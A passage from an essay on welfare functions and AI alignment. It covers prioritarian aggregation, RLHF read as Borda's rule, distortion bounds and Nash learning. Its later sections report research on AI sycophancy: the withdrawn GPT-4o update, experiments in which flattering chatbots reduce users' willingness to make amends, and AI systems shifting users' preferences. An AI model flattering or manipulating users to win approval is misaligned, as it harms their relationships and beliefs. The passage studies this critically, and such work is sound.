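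A prioritarian can choose a milder *g*, but then has to say how much priority is enough. With square roots (p = 0.5), B beats A by only 7.1 to 7, and if p is 0.6, A wins. There seems to be no way to discover the correct value by measurement. Summing welfare doesn't avoid the choice, since it sets p to 1. A utilitarian will say that counting everyone's welfare equally is a principled choice in a way that 0.5 isn't, and the prioritarian will answer that they disagree about whether this kind of equality is the right one.

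### What people choose

Harsanyi also argued that a planner should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society and choose what would be best for herself. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that William Vickrey used this device earlier and that it doesn't by itself establish priority for the worst off. A planner with a one in three chance of being in each household would choose plan A, because it offers the highest average. Rawls called the device the veil of ignorance, but he denied that the people behind it know the odds. He thought they would guard against the worst position, which favours plan C.

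Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what people do behind such a veil. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields of unequal density, with an AI assistant to help. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the denser fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out afterwards.

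The odds ratio in the table compares the two groups. A ratio of 2 would mean that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | Recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game, described to participants | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
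| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Instructions labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The best estimate comes from the two large studies, in which the veil roughly doubled the odds that people would choose to help the disadvantaged. People who chose behind the veil also tended to keep their choice. Weidinger and colleagues later gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices predicted those choices much better than their attitudes to risk did.

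These results are less useful for choosing a welfare function than they may appear. The players were dividing trees, and someone who wants to help the player with the fewest trees may simply think that an extra tree does that player more good. Weidinger and colleagues call helping that player the prioritarian option, but it is closer to the minimum rule, and participants had no intermediate option. The failure of study 5 also suggests that the word "disadvantaged" accounted for part of the effect.

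Intermediate options can attract people who would reject both extremes. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which 34 groups of five students considered four ways of distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting inequality. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich and his co-workers found support for combining a floor with maximisation. In the school example, a floor of 3 rules out A, and B has a larger sum than C. A floor of 5 leaves only C.

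In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked about life satisfaction, which is closer to welfare. In April 2025 they recruited 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party, and analysed responses from 297. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from one with a beloved job and close friends to one of illness and loneliness, and rated the life satisfaction of each from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

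Participants then faced two kinds of choice. As patients, they could keep a middling life or gamble on a better or worse one. As policymakers, they could give everyone the middling life or adopt a policy that would improve some lives and worsen others, without knowing which group they would be in. The researchers started with an even chance of the worse result and reduced it step by step, to as little as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble or policy.

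Excluding choices that involved death, 79 per cent of participants were averse to risk in their own lives and 87 per cent were averse to inequality between people. The median participant treated a step down as about 2.2 times as important as a step up when choosing for herself, and 4 times as important when choosing for society, which means accepting roughly one loser for every four winners. Aversion to inequality was almost uncorrelated with political views (r = −0.05).

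The most interesting result is that 73 per cent of participants were more cautious for society than for themselves. People who are cautious about their own lives may simply think that falling from 4 to 2 on the scale loses more welfare than rising from 4 to 6 adds. A utilitarian could agree, but would then be equally cautious for society. The additional caution looks like some extra concern for those who lose, though it could also be ordinary reluctance to harm other people by one's own decision, because the equal policy was always the safe alternative.

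Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual UK distribution, whose average is 7.45. The result was between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on how they combined participants' answers. It is also sensitive to people's tendency to give tiny probabilities too much weight. A typical correction for this shrinks the gap between this level and the average to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. Most participants still seem to reject a plain average of satisfaction scores, but the experiment doesn't establish precisely how much priority they would give to the worst off.

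### Learning a rule from past decisions

A designer could work out which rule an experienced official already follows instead of asking the public. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a computer can learn a power mean from examples. Each example gives two options, everyone's welfare under both, and the official's choice. The computer looks for the value of p that best fits the choices.

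In the school example, an official who chose B over A would show that her p was below about 0.58, and choosing B over C would show that it was above about −3.4. Further decisions would narrow the range. If the computer is given the weight the official puts on each person, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so doubling the population adds a fixed number of examples. If it also has to learn the weights, the number grows slightly faster than the population. Mistaken or inconsistent decisions increase the number needed but don't make learning impossible.

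Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 people involved, including donors and volunteers, valued the possible recipients. Pardeshi and colleagues chose values of p themselves, 2.72 in one test and −1.62 in another, and generated noisy judgements from them instead of using the non-profit's own decisions. They then checked whether the method could recover those values. With enough data and little noise it mostly could, although its estimates varied more when it was given only choices between pairs. We can't tell from this work what p the non-profit used, or whether it used a power mean at all.

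The method also assumes that the welfare numbers are correct. If household 3's scores should have been five times as large, an official who looked only at the worst-off household would choose B. But the computer, using the original scores, would treat that choice as inconsistent with her rule. The method will also produce a best-fitting p for an official who was keeping a promise or protecting a right rather than maximising any function of welfare.

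Even a perfect reconstruction would only describe what the official did. Suppose a school board has spent years favouring rich neighbourhoods. The method could show that the board gave those families twice the weight of others, which would be useful evidence against it, but an AI that adopted the same weights would continue the favouritism. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest imitating successful decision makers, but judging whether the board was successful already requires a view about how much each family's welfare should count.

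## Which welfare function does training on human feedback optimise?

Companies that train language models collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit one score to all of them. They rarely pick a value of p or reconstruct one from an official's past decisions. When people disagree about which response is better, the fitting procedure determines whose preferences prevail.

### How comparisons become a reward

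The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it works in three stages:

1. Annotators read a prompt and two possible responses, and choose the response they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every response a number, *r*, chosen to predict the annotators' choices.
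3. The developer trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The second stage normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring response *y* to response *z* is

P(*y* ≻ *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal rewards imply a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 implies 73 per cent and a gap of 2 implies 88 per cent. The developer looks for the rewards that make the total loss as small as possible, where each comparison adds

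log(1 + e^(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))).

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the winning response's reward is 1 higher than the losing response's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

This model describes one person whose choices are a little erratic. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls that person a "mythical" user, because the developer fits the model to the choices of many people who want different things. The loss also gives every comparison the same weight, so unless the developer corrects for it, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who labels 100.

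### Why the reward follows Borda's rule

Borda's rule, a voting method, scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues prove that an idealised reward model ranks responses the same way. They assume that the developer knows, for every pair of responses, what share of people prefer one to the other, and can give each response any reward.

The proof uses the fact that, where the loss is smallest, its slope with respect to the reward *r*(*y*) of any response *y* is zero. This happens only if the model's predicted win rate for *y*, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average, which is *y*'s Borda score. The predicted average is a strictly increasing function of *r*(*y*), and the function is the same for every response. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

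Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C (these are not the school plans). Sixty per cent of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
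| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although a majority prefers A to it. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Those rewards imply that only 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do. The error arises because the rewards have to match A's and B's average results, and B does much better than A against C.

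Borda's rule favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. This can protect minorities, and in this case the winner is the minority's favourite. Critics say the rule rewards blandness.

The third stage of training can make the model give one response almost every time, even if that response's reward is only slightly higher than the next best. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the ideal trained model produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*r*/λ). If the three responses were equally likely to begin with, then with λ = 1 the model gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With λ = 0.1, it gives B more than 95 per cent of the time.

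Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting a model, and treat the dissenting labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. In the example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins and the model learns to produce a different group's favourite.

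The number of labels per pair also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and others that RLHF follows majorities if only one person labels each comparison. That label is then the only vote on the pair, so the proof is consistent with the Borda result. If the developer in the example collected one label per pair from randomly chosen people, A would win both its comparisons with probability 0.36, B would win both of its comparisons with probability 0.4, and there would be a cycle with probability 0.24. So the reward would follow the majority in the data, which may not be the majority among the annotators.

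### What a real reward model adds

A real reward model is a neural network that has to score responses nobody has compared, so it can't set each response's score independently of the others. This restriction can make it violate even the weak Pareto principle. Luise Ge and others showed in 2024 that a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) that the problem can persist with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks.

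In one of their constructions, two-thirds of the voters disagree with the other third about every pair of responses except one. The model's representations of the two responses in that pair are almost identical. The loss depends mostly on the disputed pairs, so fitting them uses up the model's limited flexibility, and the resulting function happens to give the response that everybody prefers a lower score than the other.

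An AI trained on such a reward could override all its annotators even if nobody had adopted an objective standard. The proofs show that this can happen, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under idealised conditions, the simplest reward models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing which pairs annotators compare.

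Cycles cause a separate difficulty. In Dong and colleagues' example, three responses form a Condorcet cycle: two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, the reward for A would have to be log 2 higher than for B, B log 2 higher than C, and C log 2 higher than A, which is impossible. A more detailed representation of the responses helps the reward model tell them apart, but it can also expose more such cycles. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best overall fit.

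### The same rankings, a different best response

Even a perfect Borda ranking may not maximise total welfare. Assume for now that annotators choose what is better for them, and measure their utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the larger group values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The average utilities are then:

- A: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60
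- B: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46
- C: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

A utilitarian would choose A. But if the larger group values B at 0.9 instead of 0.1, B's average rises to 0.94 and a utilitarian would choose B. Nobody's ranking has changed, so no method that uses only rankings can make the utilitarian choice in both cases.

Real choices between two responses are noisier than rankings, and the noise reflects how much people care about the difference. They usually choose consistently when they care a lot and almost at random when they hardly care. Gölz and colleagues mention a simple model in which each person casts one vote, and her probability of choosing an option equals her utility for it. Someone who values one option at 0.7 and another at 0.3 votes for the first seven times in ten, so with enough voters each option's vote share is close to its average utility.

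Gölz and colleagues assume that, in a pairwise choice, each person chooses *y* over *z* with probability σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where β measures how sharply she distinguishes between the two options. If this curve were a straight line, averaging people's choices would be equivalent to averaging their utilities, and Borda's rule would pick the utilitarian option. The curve is nearly straight when β is small, but when β is large it flattens at the ends, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

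In the example, RLHF without a penalty for drifting would choose as follows:

| Larger group's utility for B | Utilitarian choice | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 20 | RLHF, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | A | B | B |
| 0.9 | B | B | B | B |

At β = 1, someone choosing between her best and worst possible responses picks the better one only 73 per cent of the time, and RLHF gets both cases right. At β = 20, people pick the better of two responses about 88 per cent of the time even when the utility gap is just 0.1. B's small advantage over C then carries enough weight for B to win in both cases. More careful annotators can therefore make the result worse by utilitarian standards.

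### How much welfare can a method lose?

The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method obtains, in the worst case over all populations. Choosing B, with an average utility of 0.46, when A would have given 0.60 is a loss by a factor of 1.3.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that β is 5 and that 32 per cent of people prefer A to B by 1, while 68 per cent prefer B to A by 0.2. The first group almost always chooses A and the second chooses B 73 per cent of the time, so overall people choose A half the time. If B is worth 0 to the first group and A is worth 0 to the second, A's average utility is 0.32 and B's is 0.14. If we swap the names of the two responses, people still choose A half the time, but B is now better by the same margin. A developer with only one choice from each person can't tell these two populations apart.

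Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The unavoidable distortion is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. An earlier proof showed that RLHF's distortion, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, lies between roughly β and a multiple of β². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper limit to twice the unavoidable amount, or about 5.1 when β is 5. They proved the same limit for Copeland's rule, so taking majority labels first doesn't worsen this guarantee. But a rule that counts only people's first choices can do exponentially worse as β rises, if there are enough candidates.

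When the trained model has to stay close to the original one, however, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, then in some cases β does not limit the distortion. The restriction may put the best response out of reach, so the developer has to rely on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, rather than only on which response ranks highest. Those gaps may not match the gaps in average utility. The results also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

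### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback does not turn comparisons into a single score. The developer trains the language model in a game against a rival model, which it wins if people prefer its response. The aim is a model whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time against any rival. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this game, not to Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities.

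For a single prompt, and without a penalty for drifting, this is the same as an older voting method called maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by majority, the model always gives it. If three responses form a symmetrical cycle, the model gives each a third of the time, so there is no need for a tie-break that permanently favours one group's preference.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest worst-case distortion possible with one comparison per person, and that it keeps roughly this guarantee when the model must stay close to the original model.

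| Method | Any response allowed | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | About β at worst | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 at worst | About β/2 at worst |

A method with a better worst case can still do worse in a particular case. In the example with β = 20, Nash learning selects A in both cases, because a majority of choices favour it, while RLHF selects B in both, so each is right in one case. RLHF's mistake reduces welfare by a factor of 1.30, and Nash learning's reduces it by a factor of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.57.

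A later paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Alipour and Goyal's result gives that description some support when choices are noisy and the model is free to move, since RLHF then comes within a factor of two of the best guarantee available. The description is much harder to defend for the worst cases in which β is large and the model must stay close to the original. How well RLHF serves total welfare in practice therefore depends on how noisy people's choices are, how developers select the pairs and how far training can move the model.

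The guarantees also depend heavily on the noise in people's choices. Gölz and colleagues note that if everyone always picks the response they like better, even the best randomised voting rules have a distortion that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible responses, and a language model has an astronomical number of those. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, obtain a finite limit without noise by assuming that people's utilities are weighted sums of a response's features. The best randomised rule then has a distortion of about the square root of the number of features, however many responses there are.

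### What one comparison per person can't show

Designers who care about the worst off have a harder task than utilitarians. Halpern and colleagues compare one response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The total utilities are equal, but the first response has a higher product and a higher minimum. If each annotator compares the two once, half choose each response. The same split would be expected if everyone were indifferent, so the data can't distinguish indifference from disagreement.

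The developer can distinguish the two possibilities by asking each person about a second pair of responses that raises the same issue. About a quarter of people will favour the first type of response both times if they are indifferent, and nearly half will if they are divided and feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences relate to a response's features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people have each kind of preference. A designer could then apply any welfare function to the result. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can provide similar information, as can measuring how long they take to decide.

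This works only if the developer records which answers came from the same person. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* what happens when answers are pooled without that record. Half the population values three responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every comparison in the pooled data is a tie, so RLHF does not favour the middle response, although it is the only one that leaves neither half with nothing. This doesn't matter to a utilitarian, because all three responses have the same total, but someone who wants to maximise the product or the minimum of the two halves' values needs the missing information to identify the middle response as the best.

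### Near-duplicate responses

A reward fitted by Borda's rule depends on which responses are in the comparison set. In the 60/40 example without noise, suppose the language model also produces three paraphrases of A. Annotators can't tell these from the original, so they choose between the versions at random. A's Borda total becomes 0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7, while B's becomes 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6. A now wins, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

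Language models routinely produce paraphrases, and the number of paraphrases of an answer is little evidence of what people want. A developer can easily remove exact copies, but not every rewording. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. If the four versions of A together carry the weight of one response, B wins again.

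The remedy requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two responses are. If two pieces of medical advice differ only by a "not", a measure based on wording would treat them as near-duplicates, while one based on meaning would treat them as opposites. Nash learning is robust to exact copies, because maximal lotteries are unaffected by them, but even very close paraphrases can change its result. Ge and colleagues' limits on distortion depend only on the number of features, so duplicates don't worsen them.

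### Systems with an explicit welfare function

Some researchers choose the aggregation rule openly. Zhong and colleagues record which party made each comparison, estimate a separate reward function for each party, and then combine these functions by taking their sum, product or minimum.

Each party may supply little data, so the method assumes that the parties' reward functions share some structure and learns it from all of their data. It also estimates each party's welfare cautiously, so that it does not favour a response just because few people have judged it. Zhong and colleagues prove limits on how far the result can fall short of the best one. But they take the list of parties and their weights as given, and they assume that people answer honestly. They acknowledge later work by Kleine Buening and others showing that methods of this kind can reward dishonest answers.

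Max-min RLHF, by Chakraborty and others, applies the minimum rule. It fits a mixture of reward models to people's preferences, without data on who belongs to which group, and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group that does worst. Chakraborty and others worried that ordinary RLHF would reflect the majority's preferences at the expense of minorities'. The worry is reasonable, though the 60/40 example shows that RLHF can also favour a minority's first choice. The number of groups in the mixture matters a great deal under their rule, because a small group that the model merges into a larger one loses its protection.

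Bakker and others (2022) trained language models to find consensus among people with different preferences. According to Zhong and colleagues, Bakker's team used isoelastic welfare functions, which rank outcomes in the same way as power means. This approach lets a designer choose how much priority to give less satisfied people. The Habermas Machine has a related purpose, and Halpern and colleagues mention it as an AI mediator for group deliberation. Deliberation may change people's preferences before any rule combines them, so a mediator could reduce the disagreement left to resolve.

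In the most detailed application, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what they wanted a system for allocating donor hearts to achieve, instead of asking which of two patients should get a heart. Participants compared pairs of outcomes for the whole system, described by six measures such as years of life gained per donor and the share of disadvantaged patients who receive a transplant. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers, and needed about 40 questions per person to estimate how much weight that person gave each measure.

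The survey had 26 respondents from academic communities. The estimated weights correctly predicted about 76 per cent of their answers to ten further questions. Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the respondents' weights. This is a utilitarian rule because, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, averaging the weights gives the same ranking as adding up the utilities. Life-years gained received the largest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28.

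They used the averaged weights to train an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation based on American data from April to December 2019. The table compares this policy with the existing American one and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

| Outcome | Existing policy | Most life-years | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
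| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The "best possible score" is the score a policy with perfect foresight would have achieved under the respondents' averaged weights. Most of the improvement over the existing policy comes from pursuing life-years, which the simple rule does without any survey. The survey weights matter mainly for disadvantaged patients, who do better under the trained policy than under either alternative.

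Here the designers chose the sum deliberately, and critics can see what it leaves out. The weights for biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some respondents gave those patients far more weight than the average. The researchers also scaled each person's weights to add up to 1. Like scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The utilities are the respondents' views about how a transplant system should perform, so maximising their sum gives 26 people more of what they want from the system, which is different from maximising the welfare of the patients waiting for hearts.

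## Do AI systems trained on approval serve people's welfare?

The comparisons between RLHF and its alternatives assumed that people choose the response that is better for them. If they don't, training on their choices can fail to serve their welfare even when the system has only one user. For example, a user may give a thumbs up to a reply that tells her she was right to shout at her sister, and then lose touch with her sister.

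A thumbs up records one preference, often formed within seconds. To find out whether approval tracks welfare, researchers need another measure to compare it with, and choosing one usually means assuming a particular view of welfare.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

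OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores the candid reply at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30 per cent of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.68 to 0.62. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

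Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

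OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching when it decided to withdraw the update, so some users may have disliked the model after using it for a weekend. The withdrawal was therefore not necessarily a case of a company overruling its users for their own good. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, and its account gives no figures for users' ratings or for any harm they suffered. The episode is good evidence that a developer can regret releasing a model that does well on approval, but it is weak evidence about users' welfare, which nobody measured.

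### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones.

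They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

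| | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Set-up | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | Live chat about a real conflict |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

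In the live chat, flattered participants were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but the reply influenced them just as much.

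In the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, an earlier version of the paper). They had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

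Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, and those who received flattery rated it more highly than others rated criticism. Annotators in RLHF usually compare two responses side by side, so they might notice the flattery and choose differently. The experiment's ratings are closer to those that users give in ordinary chats.

Neither main outcome measures welfare. Feeling less sure of being right may be unpleasant, and an apology may mostly benefit the person who receives it. An objective-list theorist could say that flattery made participants worse off because it damages friendship or virtue. To reach the same conclusion, a preference theorist would have to add that participants wanted to keep the relationship, and a hedonist would have to add that keeping it would make them happier. In the live chat, nobody had even established that the participant was in the wrong.

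### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often people come to harm in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study calls an interaction disempowering if it moves users towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

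A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's belief that spies are following her, and a user asking it to script every message to her boyfriend. Another Claude model rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is not a demanding test on a four-level scale.

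Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. These last two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

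Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. So did interactions in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, but this is less informative than it looks because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. Someone who has just said she regrets taking advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

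These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A further test suggests that a trained reward model need not share the bias in raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Selecting replies this way barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the behaviour.

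The study's standard resembles a preference theory that counts settled values instead of passing wants, but it also requires accurate beliefs. It is not a developmental standard. For example, the researchers do not think someone is disempowered if she loses the ability to navigate by the stars once she has GPS. Kraut might disagree if she had enjoyed exercising that skill.

Trials that follow people over time come closer to measuring welfare. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and others and one by Luettgau and others, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. Luettgau's team also found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, so their willingness to act on it is poor evidence that it does them good. Finding no benefit doesn't show that the advice harmed anyone, though. The implications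 of such a trial also depend on whether researchers ask people about their mood, which suits a hedonist, or about whether their lives are going as they want, which suits a preference theorist.

### Would informed users still approve?

A preference theorist can accept all these findings without appealing to objective goods. If welfare depends on what people would want when well informed, a quick thumbs up is not a reliable measure of it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Someone who wants an honest opinion but hears her own repeated back has not got what she wanted, although she thinks she has. Even Heathwood's simple theory, which counts people's actual desires without correcting them first, can treat that as a frustrated desire. Similarly, a user who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted probably cared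 all along about speaking to her partner in her own words.

If this explanation is right, people will rate flattery lower once they recognise it. Cheng and colleagues think this may happen, just as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. At the end of the live experiment, after collecting the ratings, they told participants which kind of chatbot they had used. Asking for a second rating then would have tested the prediction with little extra effort.

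An objective-list theorist and a preference theorist would disagree about a user who knows that a chatbot flatters her, has thought carefully about the effects, and still prefers it. If the flattery leads her to lose several friendships that she no longer wants, the objective-list theorist can say that she is worse off. None of these studies identifies such users, though Sharma and colleagues mention that high ratings might reflect a robust desire to defer to the chatbot, which more information might not change. So far, the evidence supports a distinction between immediate and informed preferences much better than it supports any particular list of goods.

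### When the system changes what people want

Information helps less when a system changes the preferences it is scored on. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. In that case, people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this problem mathematically. They let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each state its own reward function, *R*_θ, whereas the usual approach gives her one fixed reward function, *R*. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. Someone therefore has to decide which state's reward function to use for each action before the rewards can be added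 up.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same material at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Assume that Bob always scores doing nothing at 0, and that he starts in his natural state. Over three days, the two simplest policies score as follows:

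| Policy | Scored by his initial preferences | Scored by his preferences each day | Scored by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show them every day | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | +300 |

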